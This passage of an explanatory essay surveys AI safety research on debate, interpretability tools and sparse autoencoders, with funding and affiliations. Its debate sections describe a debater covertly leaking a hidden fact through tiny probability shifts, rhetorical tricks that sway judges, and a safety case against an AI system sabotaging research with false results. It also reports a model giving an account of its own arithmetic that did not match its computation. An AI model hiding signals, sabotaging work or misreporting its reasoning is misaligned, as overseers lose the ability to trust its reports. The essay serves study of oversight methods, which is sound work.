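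The 2025 paper aims to recover the short debates. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts as before, but Bob, the estimator, only gives probabilities and no longer has to find the false part. In the example with x, if Alice makes four ranges, Bob can say that exactly one of her four claims is false and give each a 25% chance of being false. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. Her reward is larger the further off he is, but only if she gets the direction right. Since she doesn't know where the factor is either, she can't expect to gain much. If she splits the range again, Bob's typical error shrinks from one in four to one in sixteen.

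Bob can do this with computing power comparable to Alice's. But his work grows roughly eightfold with each additional part, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

This protection can also hurt honest provers, because Bob can defeat a correct argument by doubting many of its parts a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts have only a limited effect on the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, a few flawed studies won't change what the majority found. A correct argument that is less stable may lose. That is a reasonable tradeoff for safety, but it could rule out some valuable arguments, and the paper doesn't test how many real ones are stable enough.

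The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin found the error, fixed it and became co-authors. Both universities are public. By then the other authors worked at Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

### Experiments with people and language models

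The theory can't show whether real judges find the truth. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this at NYU with questions about science fiction stories. Two debaters who had read the story argued before a judge who had not, one for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. Each debater could show the judge short quotations from the story. The judge could ask questions and decide when to stop, but lost a few points for every extra round.

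The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which should happen less often as debaters become more skilled. In consultancy, 52% of the errors came from experts who hid the relevant evidence, and more skilled experts should be better at hiding it.

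The 19 participants included 12 members of the university's debate team and 6 of the researchers. The researchers added consultancy only in June, four months after they started collecting debates, so the two conditions weren't perfectly matched. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 might not yet argue or deceive well enough for the difference to appear.

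Better debaters did help in a 2024 study by Akbir Khan of University College London and his co-authors, several of them at Anthropic. Language models debated questions about stories like those in the NYU study. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help, and weaker language models reached 76%, compared with 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate. Irving and colleagues had themselves worried that training a powerful system to be convincing amounts to training it to deceive, and this result is some evidence against that.

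Zachary Kenton and his co-authors at Google DeepMind extended the tests to mathematics, programming and logic that year, with weaker language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task. When the debaters had read a text that the judge hadn't, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate may therefore have worked so well on stories largely because it gave judges information they lacked. It was originally meant to help judges who have the information but can't reason well enough to use it, and the evidence that it does this is much weaker.

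Affiliations show part of the support for this research. Samuel Bowman, who co-wrote both the NYU and London papers, worked at Anthropic as well as NYU, and another NYU author also worked at the AI company Cohere.

### Can style beat evidence?

In 2018 Irving and colleagues worried that judges might believe whatever they wanted to hear, and suggested training the judges or taking a majority vote among several of them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested a related danger at Brown University in October 2026, in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). They had language models write debates about who was guilty in four detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: jargon, extra length, logical fallacies, or repeated appeals to information that the judge had seen early on. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

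The tricks moved verdicts toward the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. They worked whether the suspect was guilty or innocent. Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

The study by Liu and colleagues is good evidence that style affects judges, but "compromised" is too strong. They added a trick to one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent never had a chance to expose it. The case for debate depends on that chance. One of their results suggests that exposing a trick would matter, because people who correctly identified the side using a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. The researchers also kept only tricks that had swayed at least one of six language models, which probably made the effect larger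 than it would have been with a random sample of tricks.

A less prominent but more worrying result is that judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the correct answer spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The researchers interpret this as an effect of speaking order, but the order never changed within a story, so two of the stories may have been harder. Either way, judges did little better than chance overall. Unlike the NYU judges, they couldn't ask questions, and each debate had only six speeches. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges checklists that direct them to the evidence and to each side's replies, but nobody has tried this yet in this setting.

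### Governments take up debate

Irving has continued to work on debate while moving between different kinds of employer. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving mentions leading teams at OpenAI and then DeepMind before moving to the British institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Reflections on AISI*, Irving's later account, dates the move from DeepMind to December 2023 and the start of work at the institute to April 2024. Irving has since left to start a nonprofit, and 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, introduces Irving as cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new alignment research group.

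In 2025 Marie Buhl, Irving and two colleagues at the institute sketched a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, like those engineers write for nuclear plants. Their case concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The argument has four parts: the system has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays honest while in use, and its work can tolerate occasional errors. The first part could fail if training never explores some dishonest strategies, and the second could fail because of the obfuscated arguments problem. Buhl and her colleagues presented the sketch as a way to identify missing research, not as proof that any system is safe.

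The institute's theorists have also studied how much of a debate the judge needs to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe a protocol in *Debate is efficient with your time* in which one debater writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and the other points to one that is wrong. The judge reads the pointer, the disputed result and its two inputs, which total about 23 bits for a computation with a million operations. They proved that a judge can decide every problem solvable by debate by reading a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the question's length.

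The paper concludes that a question of a million bits needs only around 20 queries however complex the problem is. This is an overstatement, because its formula depends on the size of the computation that checks the debate. If that size is the cube of the question's length, the formula gives about 63 queries. That is still a small number, but the paper again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the result doesn't address obfuscated arguments. One co-author, Mario Szegedy of Rutgers University, had also co-written a famous 1998 paper on checking proofs by reading only a few bits, so a contributor to the older theory had finally helped write a debate paper.

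The Australian government funded research that raises a different objection. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) was written at CSIRO, the national science agency. It acknowledges funding from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources and collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute. The researchers point out that a debater can win honestly and still pursue another goal through its choice of true arguments. In a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, for example, it could pick evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, which the judge never asked about.

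They made this precise using the 2023 Google DeepMind method, in which Alice reports a probability at every step. She can shift each report slightly up or down to signal a hidden yes-or-no fact. If the shifts are small enough, Bob can't successfully challenge any single report, and her chance of winning barely changes. The signal builds up over the debate. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. At a sensitivity of 1, the proof covers shifts of up to about 0.04 percentage points, and revealing one such fact with shifts of that size would take on the order of millions of steps.

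Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge a pattern across reports as well as a single report. Honest errors tend to cancel out over many steps, while a deliberate shift in one direction doesn't, so averaging over more steps exposes smaller shifts. The judge has to do more checking, and a debater could still hide a signal that doesn't consistently push in one direction.

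## Visualizing neurons, tracing circuits and testing them by intervention

Interpretability researchers study how a neural network produces its answers by looking inside it, whereas a judge in a debate sees only the evidence that the debaters present. With good enough tools, people could check how a system reached a conclusion without relying on the system's explanation of itself.

Visualization produces pictures of what activates a neuron (one unit of the network). Circuit analysis uses the weights between connected neurons to explain what they compute. Interventions change something inside the network to see whether its output changes. University researchers started the work on visualization and contributed many of the intervention tests, while researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic developed circuit analysis.

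### Pictures of what excites a neuron

Researchers can display the weights of a first-layer neuron as an image, because each weight belongs to one pixel. Neurons in later layers receive their input from other neurons, so their weights don't form a picture. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues at the University of Montreal instead searched for the image that makes a chosen neuron most active, a method they called activation maximization.

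Activation maximization adjusts an image while keeping the network's weights fixed, the reverse of training. The program starts with random pixels, calculates how brightening each pixel would affect the neuron's activation (the number it outputs), and changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation. It repeats these adjustments until the activation stops rising.

Suppose a neuron's activation is found by tripling the left pixel's brightness and subtracting the right pixel's. With both pixels at 0.5, the activation is 1. A small step brightens the left pixel to 0.8 and darkens the right one to 0.4, raising the activation to 2. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image to a fixed overall intensity after each step, because otherwise more extreme pixel values could keep raising the activation.

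The researchers were surprised that nine random starting images usually led to roughly the same picture. But their networks had learned from handwritten digits and from patches of photographs only 12 pixels wide. With patches 20 pixels wide, the search no longer led to one picture, and the researchers doubted that such simple pictures would exist for much larger images.

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman at Oxford got recognizable pictures from a much larger network, which had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They searched for the image that maximized a category's score minus a penalty for intense pixels, and wrote that they were applying Erhan's method. They also introduced a way to make saliency maps for such networks. These maps mark the pixels in a photograph where a small change would affect the score most.

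In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) of New York University worked backward from an active neuron to the parts of a photograph that had activated it, with the aim of building better networks. The resulting images showed that the early layers of a leading network captured little medium-scale detail and introduced artifacts. After they changed those layers, the network's top five guesses missed the right category for 16.5% of photographs, down from 18.2%.

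They also covered parts of photographs with a gray square. When the square hid the face of a Pomeranian but not the ball in the same picture, the network's answer changed to "tennis ball". This test shows which parts of a particular photograph the answer depended on, which a picture of the pattern that most strongly activates a neuron does not.

### DeepDream and Google's visualizations

Google engineers made these pictures famous. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started with noise and adjusted it toward an image that a network would classify as a banana. This worked only when they required neighboring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. The network's images of dumbbells included muscular arms, perhaps because every dumbbell in its training images had someone holding it. The team also started from ordinary photographs and amplified whatever a layer detected,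 which turned clouds into birds. This technique became known as DeepDream.

Without such constraints, the search tends to find noise that strongly activates a neuron but doesn't resemble anything in a real photograph. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, reduced the noise by slightly shifting, rotating and resizing the image before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes build up. The paper credits Erhan's group with the method's "core idea", and the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) also says that Erhan, Bengio and others introduced the method. The academic origin of activation maximization is therefore well documented, although Google produced its best-known pictures. Google later released its software, Lucid, for anyone to use, and Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced the release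 in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*.

### Reading a circuit from its weights

A picture of what excites a neuron doesn't explain how the neuron detects it. At OpenAI, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried to explain how neurons do this by studying circuits, which are groups of connected neurons and the weights between them. Their main example in *Zoom In* was InceptionV1, an image network from Google.

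One of its layers contains neurons that respond to curves, each at a different angle. Each of these neurons gets much of its input from cruder curve detectors in earlier layers, through five-by-five grids of weights. When a cruder detector has a similar orientation, the positive weights in its grid lie along the shape of a curve, so the later neuron becomes active when the cruder detectors respond to pieces of a curve in the right places. Detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights and suppress the later neuron. To test this explanation, the researchers set the weights by hand to follow the same procedure, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

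Olah and colleagues proposed that networks consist of understandable features, that the weights connecting these features form understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They called all three claims speculative and had only anecdotal evidence for the last.

Their biggest obstacle was that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron that responds to five features connects to another that responds to five, the single weight between them covers 25 possible connections between features. In one case, the network had a neuron that detected only cars, then spread that information across neurons in the next layer that mainly detected dogs. The researchers called this superposition and suspected that it lets a network represent more features than it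 has neurons. Sparse autoencoders later became the main way researchers tried to undo superposition. These are small networks that rewrite internal activity as a few active features out of many.

Circuit analysis moved between companies as its researchers changed jobs. Chris Olah was a Google intern in 2015 and a research scientist there in March 2018, then worked at OpenAI and later at Anthropic. According to *Zoom In*, Olah first tried to explain neurons through their weights in 2018, so some of this work may have begun at Google. The paper also thanks Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Amanda Askell, who all later co-wrote Anthropic's papers on circuits.

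### How an induction head works

At Anthropic, the researchers turned to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each word or word fragment in the text, and each layer adds to the numbers in these lists. Parts called attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones, while parts called MLPs process each position separately.

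Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied very small transformers and described a circuit that continues repeated text. If B followed A earlier in a text, the circuit predicts B when A appears again. Bau Lab, David Bau's research group, credits Olah in its course notes with discovering the circuit in a two-layer model.

For example, a text begins "Marek Nowak met the mayor before Marek", and the next word should be "Nowak". Treating each word as one unit, the circuit works as follows:

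1. An attention head in an earlier layer copies information about each word to the position after it. The position of "Nowak" now contains the information that "Marek" came just before.
2. At the second "Marek", a head in a later layer compares the current word with this copied information at every position. It finds a match at "Nowak".
3. The same head copies "Nowak" to the current position, which makes "Nowak" a more likely prediction.

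The induction head, which is in the later layer, gives every position a matching score. It converts the scores into shares of attention by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. If the match scores 5 and the other six positions score 0, "Nowak" gets e⁵ / (e⁵ + 6), or about 96% of the attention. The name doesn't need to have appeared in the training data.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) investigated whether induction heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what comes next. They found that the heads form during training just as this ability suddenly improves. They had strong causal evidence for small models without MLPs, but only correlational evidence for larger models, where something else that develops at the same time could be responsible.

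In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and co-authors at Anthropic traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model already in commercial use. Instead of single neurons, they studied features extracted with a relative of the sparse autoencoder. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features related to Texas became active first and led to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

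### Information that is present but unused

Linear probes are an older method that, unlike the Dallas experiment, takes measurements inside a model without intervening. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio trained a simple classifier at each layer of a network to predict the right category from a weighted sum of that layer's activations. They compared probes to thermometers because a probe doesn't affect the network it measures. In a 50-layer image network, the probes' error rate fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the end.

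The later layers put the information in the pixels into a form that a simple classifier can use, but no layer can add information about the photograph. Alain and Bengio illustrated this with a photograph of a lion and the same picture as raw computer code. The code contained more information, but a person could recognize the lion only in the photograph.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a layer, but the network may not use it. Consider a toy network with two internal neurons that outputs a score for "dog". Neuron D is 1 if the picture contains a dog, and neuron G is 1 if it contains grass. The score is

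$$\text{score} = 4D + 0G - 2$$

A probe can detect grass perfectly by reading G. For a dog on grass, the score is 2. Setting G to 0 leaves the score at 2, but setting D to 0 lowers it to −2. These interventions show that the network relies on D and ignores G, which the probe couldn't reveal.

Alain and Bengio tested probes on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Before the network was trained, when its weights were still random, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. A probe can therefore succeed on features that the network never learned.

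### Matching neurons with concepts

Probes combine many neurons. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues at MIT instead tested whether single neurons match concepts that people recognize. They collected images in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and textures, and compared the marked areas with those where each neuron was most active. They scored each match by dividing the overlap between the two areas by the total area they cover together. If a neuron highlights 100 pixels, a lamp covers 100, and 50 pixels are in both, the score is 50/150, or about 0.33.

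The researchers counted a neuron as a detector if its best score across the images was above 0.04. This threshold is low, but changing it didn't change how networks ranked. In the last layer they studied, raters found 71% of the automatic labels descriptive, compared with 91% of human-written labels. The method can also miss meaningful neurons, because it recognizes only concepts in its image collection.

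### Restoring one piece of a computation

Activation patching tests which internal states affect an answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to study how GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They ran the model three times:

1. In the clean run, they entered the normal sentence and saved all the internal activations.
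2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so the model usually lost the answer.
3. In the restored run, they kept the noise but put one saved activation back, at one layer and one word, and let the model continue.

If the probability of "Seattle" is 10% in the corrupted run and 50% in the restored run, the activation has an effect of 40 percentage points. The researchers repeated this measurement for every layer and word.

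Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in a middle layer, at the last word fragment of the subject, recovered up to 8.7 points. MLPs had a larger effect than attention at this location. Meng and colleagues took the statistical framework from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and credited a 2020 study of gender bias with showing how to apply it to language models.

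They then tested whether these MLPs store facts by changing their weights. They treated one weight matrix W as a memory in which a key k, the activity produced by "Space Needle", retrieves a value v that represents facts about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they searched for a new value v* that makes the model answer "Paris", and changed the matrix to

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

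Multiplying the new matrix by k gives Wk + (v* − Wk) = v*, so the memory now returns the new value. The update uses the matrix C, which describes how keys usually vary, to keep the change small for other subjects.

In a test of 7,500 false statements, the false answer became more likely than the true one almost every time, and in 96.4% of cases when the question was reworded. For similar subjects, the right answer was still more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edits. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced that figure to 40.4%. Edits to the middle layers, roughly where patching had found the largest effects, carried over best to new wordings. The edits work in only one direction, so changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change which landmark it names for Seattle.

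### When an appealing explanation is wrong

The main objection to this work is that people readily find meaning in pictures and diagrams, even when there is none. A convincing explanation could still miss what matters, which would be dangerous if a developer relied on it to declare a system safe.

A single picture of what a neuron detects can easily mislead. In *Feature Visualization*, one neuron's picture showed eyes and the top of a dog's head, but when the researchers generated several different pictures for it, the common element was fur. Real photographs confirmed this, and the neuron even responded to a spoon with a texture and color similar to fur.

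A 2013 study by Christian Szegedy and co-authors found that random mixtures of neurons seemed as meaningful as single neurons. If that were true, finding a concept that fits a neuron would reveal little about how the network is organized. Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing a layer's 256 neurons with random mixtures of them. The mixtures preserved all the information but matched 80% fewer concepts. This is good evidence that single neurons are more meaningful than random mixtures, at least in that network. *Feature Visualization* reported that random mixtures often look meaningful too, though less often than neurons, so a meaningful appearance is still weak evidence of how a network is organized.

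Olah and colleagues answered the objection by requiring several independent tests. For curve detectors, they combined generated pictures, real photographs, artificial curves and rotated images with evidence from the weights. They argued that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit it, so a wrong prediction would count against the explanation. This is much better than relying on an attractive picture, but it is slow. The tests also didn't rule out that something rare might activate the same neurons, and the researchers couldn't explain many of the smaller weights.

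Interventions can mislead as well. Meng and colleagues took their successful edits as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts. Peter Hase and co-authors later changed facts by editing weights outside the places that patching had identified. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applied the same editing method to a different kind of language model, cites their result as a reason to test several locations. The patching results still show that the restored states affect the answer. But a successful edit shows only that changing those weights can control the answer, because a later part of the model may be able to override a fact stored elsewhere.

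A model's explanation of how it reached an answer may not match its computation. In the 2025 Anthropic study, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one path and working out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of carrying the 1.

### Who paid for the tools

The funding acknowledgments show much more public money behind the university work than behind the company work:

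| Work | Where | Funding named |
|---|---|---|
| Erhan and colleagues, 2009 | Montreal | None |
| Simonyan and colleagues, 2013 | Oxford | European Research Council, hardware from Nvidia |
| Zeiler and Fergus, 2013 | New York University | NSF, Microsoft Research, Sloan Fellowship |
| Alain and Bengio, 2016 | Montreal | Canadian and Quebec research agencies, CIFAR |
| Bau and colleagues, 2017 | MIT | NSF, US Defense Department, MIT, Toyota, Google, Amazon, Facebook, Nvidia |
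| *Feature Visualization*, 2017 | Google | None |
| Olah and colleagues, 2020 | OpenAI | Support from OpenAI |
| Meng and colleagues, 2022 | MIT, Northeastern, Technion | Open Philanthropy, DARPA, Israel Science Foundation, Azrieli Foundation |

Only the Open Philanthropy grant had alignment as its stated purpose, and it came 13 years after activation maximization was introduced. The academic researchers mostly wanted to compare networks, improve them or understand why they worked. The two Anthropic papers on transformers list only Anthropic as an employer, and the one on induction heads begins with a statement that safety is becoming more important.

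Of the researchers discussed here, only Meng and colleagues acknowledge support from DARPA's explainable AI program, known as XAI. The program aimed to help people understand, appropriately trust and manage the AI systems they use. David Gunning, who had managed it, and his co-authors wrote in a 2021 retrospective that DARPA formulated XAI in 2015 and that four years of research began in 2017. *Network Dissection* appeared in April 2017, too early for the program to have paid for much of it. Judging by its number, the XAI contract that supported Kevin Meng and David Bau dates from 2018, well before their work on GPT-2. XAI therefore helped pay for an important intervention method, but visualization and the first probes were in use before its research began.

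Bau had moved from MIT to Northeastern University by then. He could continue this work outside a company because OpenAI had released GPT-2's parameters. Patching requires access to a model's internal activations, so university researchers depend on open-weight models and, for the largest ones, on shared computing. They could not have done the 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku without Anthropic's cooperation, because Anthropic has not released that model's parameters.

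## Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is why one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, researchers should study patterns of activity across many neurons instead of single neurons. Sparse autoencoders are the best-known way to look for these patterns.

The mathematics of sparse autoencoders comes from a 1996 model of the brain's visual cortex that was partly funded by the US government's National Institute of Mental Health. AI companies invested heavily in the method from 2022 to 2024. In 2025 Google DeepMind cut back its research on sparse autoencoders after a much simpler tool did better on a practical task.

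### Two neurons and three features

Suppose a network has two neurons and has learned three features. French text activates only the first neuron, and text about baseball activates only the second. Text about tax law activates both, the first at 0.6 and the second at 0.8. Each neuron therefore responds to two unrelated kinds of text.

Suppose the neurons read 3 and 4. Tax law with a weight of 5 would produce exactly these readings, because 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4, but so would French with a weight of 3 plus baseball with a weight of 4. Two readings can't determine three unknown weights without a further assumption. According to *Explaining taking features out of superposition*, the usual assumption is that only a few features are active at once and that their weights are never negative.

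The method writes the activity x as a sum of directions d₁ to dₘ, one for each feature, with weights z₁ to zₘ. It looks for the directions and weights that make this quantity small:

$$\left\| x - \sum_{i} z_i d_i \right\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} |z_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activity and the sum. The second is a penalty on the weights, and λ sets its strength. Both explanations of the readings have zero error, but the weights add up to 5 for tax law alone and 7 for French plus baseball, so the method selects tax law. This is the wrong explanation if the text was a French report on a baseball game.

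The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. With λ at 1, the total is lowest when tax law has a weight of 4.5 instead of 5. The error rises by 0.25, but the penalty falls by 0.5.

The program learns the directions itself. In sparse coding, the older form of the method, it searches for the best weights for each example, adjusts the directions to reduce the remaining error, and repeats. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with a small neural network. Its encoder calculates all the weights in a single step, and its decoder adds up the weighted directions. This is much faster on billions of examples, though the encoder may miss weights that a search would find. Researchers then read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and try to identify what those texts have in common.

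### A model of the visual cortex

Bruno Olshausen and David Field were trying to explain why cells in the first visual area of the cortex respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale. Earlier learning programs had failed to produce a full set of such detectors from photographs. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field tried a program designed only to preserve the information in each image and to use few active elements to represent it.

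The researchers trained the program on small patches from ten photographs of nature in the American Northwest. After about 400,000 patches, most of its 192 learned patterns were edge detectors much like those in the cortex. Principal components analysis, a standard way of summarizing data that doesn't favor sparseness, produced patterns that mostly didn't resemble any known cells. The program also recovered the sparse components that the researchers had built into artificial images.

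Their formula has the same two parts as the one above, and one of the three penalties they tried was the absolute value, which sparse autoencoders later used. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) examined codes with more elements than the input has dimensions, as in a network with more features than neurons.

Both researchers worked at Cornell University when they did the 1996 study. The National Institute of Mental Health gave both of them grants for research on vision, decades before anyone used the method to inspect a language model.

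### Word senses and the first transformer

Language researchers had a similar problem with word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in many language programs. A single number in a vector usually means nothing, and a word with several senses has only one vector. A group at Carnegie Mellon University turned word vectors into longer, sparser ones in 2015, with money from NSF, DARPA and the US Army.

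*Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), by Sanjeev Arora and co-authors, used sparse coding to separate a word's different senses. It described each word as a combination of at most five of about 2,000 directions. For "tie", these included clothing, sports results, electrical wiring and, mistakenly, opera singers. In one test, the program had to pick a word's true senses from a list of 20. When it picked four, 65% of its choices were right and it found 75% of the true senses. Graduate students who weren't native English speakers did about as well. NSF, the Simons Foundation and the Office of Naval Research funded the work, and IBM supported one author with a fellowship.

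Olshausen, by then at Berkeley, joined this line of research as a co-author of *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019). The team split the word vector for "apple" into technology, fruit, dessert and organism. They couldn't identify a meaning for somewhat under 10% of their 1,000 directions. They also noted that another group had applied a sparse autoencoder to word vectors in 2018, so the autoencoder was not a company invention either.

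In March 2021 Olshausen and three co-authors applied sparse coding to BERT, a transformer, and learned one set of directions for all 12 layers (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*). One direction responded to "left" when it meant "departed". Using that direction alone, a classifier could tell whether "left" was a verb about as well as a version of BERT trained for such tasks. Another direction responded to strings of adjectives, such as "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling". Its activation fell only from 9.5 to 8.2 when the researchers substituted negative adjectives, and it was zero for an unrelated sentence. This is good evidence that the direction tracked the grammatical pattern rather than praise, though the researchers checked only a few directions this closely.

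Neither of these papers names a funder. The 2021 paper lists researchers from Facebook's AI laboratory, Berkeley and New York University, so a company probably paid some of the salaries. It doesn't cite the 1996 vision paper, even though Olshausen co-wrote both, so a reader tracing citations would have to go through the 2019 paper to connect them. The researchers wanted better visualization and didn't present their work as a way to make AI systems safe.

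### Who published first

The safety motive came with a 2022 Anthropic paper, which showed how small artificial networks can pack many features into few neurons, a phenomenon called superposition. Later that year, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, responded with *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. It created artificial activity from known features and showed that a simple autoencoder with a penalty on its weights could recover those features.

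Conjecture's code was proprietary. *Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* repeated the artificial test and provided its own public code. It noted that the original method had struggled on real models, although an update looked promising on extremely small ones.

Sharkey then worked with four other researchers to train sparse autoencoders on real language models. They first posted their results in September 2023, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024). To test how interpretable a feature was, they had a language model write an explanation of it and then use the explanation to predict when the feature would be active. By this test, their features were easier to interpret than those from comparable methods. Training the autoencoders took orders of magnitude less computing than training the language models. The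 researchers hoped to contribute to "enumerative safety", in which researchers would list all of a model's features and use the list to guarantee that the model won't do something dangerous, such as deceive people.

About three weeks later, Trenton Bricken and co-authors at Anthropic published a more detailed study of a one-layer transformer. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of activity from its 512 neurons and extracted between 512 and about 131,000 features, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences.

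Yun and colleagues were therefore the first to apply sparse coding to a transformer, and Huben and colleagues published on sparse autoencoders in language models before Anthropic did. Anthropic acknowledged the earlier reports and described them as independent responses to its 2022 paper. But the groups had some contact. Bricken had commented on Conjecture's report before it was published and had repeated its artificial experiment at Anthropic. We can't tell from the publication dates who had the idea first.

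Companies were the first to apply the method to very large models. In May 2024 Adly Templeton and co-authors at Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and when the researchers strengthened it enough, Claude described itself as the bridge. In June Leo Gao and co-authors at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. They kept a fixed number of the strongest features for each input instead of penalizing weights, and found that results improved predictably as autoencoders got larger. One of the co-authors, Gabriel Goh, had used sparse coding in 2016 to look for meaningful features in neural networks.

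In the summer of 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. This let university groups study the models' features without paying to train their own autoencoders.

### Google DeepMind changes its mind

In spring 2024 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind said its two main goals were to apply sparse autoencoders to larger models and to study the basic science behind them. The team had also developed a widely used improvement, described in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024). It separates the choice of features from the estimate of their strength, which avoids the shrinkage in the tax law example.

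In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that the team was "deprioritising fundamental SAE [sparse autoencoder] research for the moment". Seven of the eight authors had also written the 2024 paper, so they were criticizing a method they had worked on themselves.

The researchers wanted a test that would matter even to people who don't care about interpretability, so they chose detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2. They compared a linear probe with probes that used only sparse features, training all of them on 4,046 prompts and testing them on 3,850 from other sources. The test prompts included unfamiliar jailbreaks (wording designed to trick a model into complying) and harmless requests that looked harmful.

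The linear probe did better than the sparse features on new prompts. The team had expected it to do better only on familiar ones, because a probe that can use only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn coincidences in the training data. On the new prompts, the linear probe ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one more than 99.9% of the time, and the best single sparse feature did worse. Combining several features gave nearly perfect results on familiar prompts but worked less well on new ones. Retraining the autoencoders on real conversations helped, but the sparse features still did worse than the linear probe.

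This was partly because the autoencoders had lost information. A linear probe trained on an autoencoder's reconstruction did worse than one trained on the original activity, and the gap was largest on the new prompts.

Smith and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders. They had used the autoencoders' features to find that only the harmless training prompts included questions, so a probe could have succeeded partly by looking for question marks. The team corrected such differences before the main test, which also helped the linear probe.

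This result alone wouldn't have made Smith and colleagues change direction. Other attempts to use sparse autoencoders, such as removing knowledge from a model, had also been disappointing. The features also had known flaws. In one, called absorption, a feature for words beginning with S might stay inactive on "short" because a more specific feature already carries that information. The team turned to other subjects, including test models built to deceive and models that reason in writing, but said it was not giving up on sparse autoencoders entirely.

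### Replies and further tests

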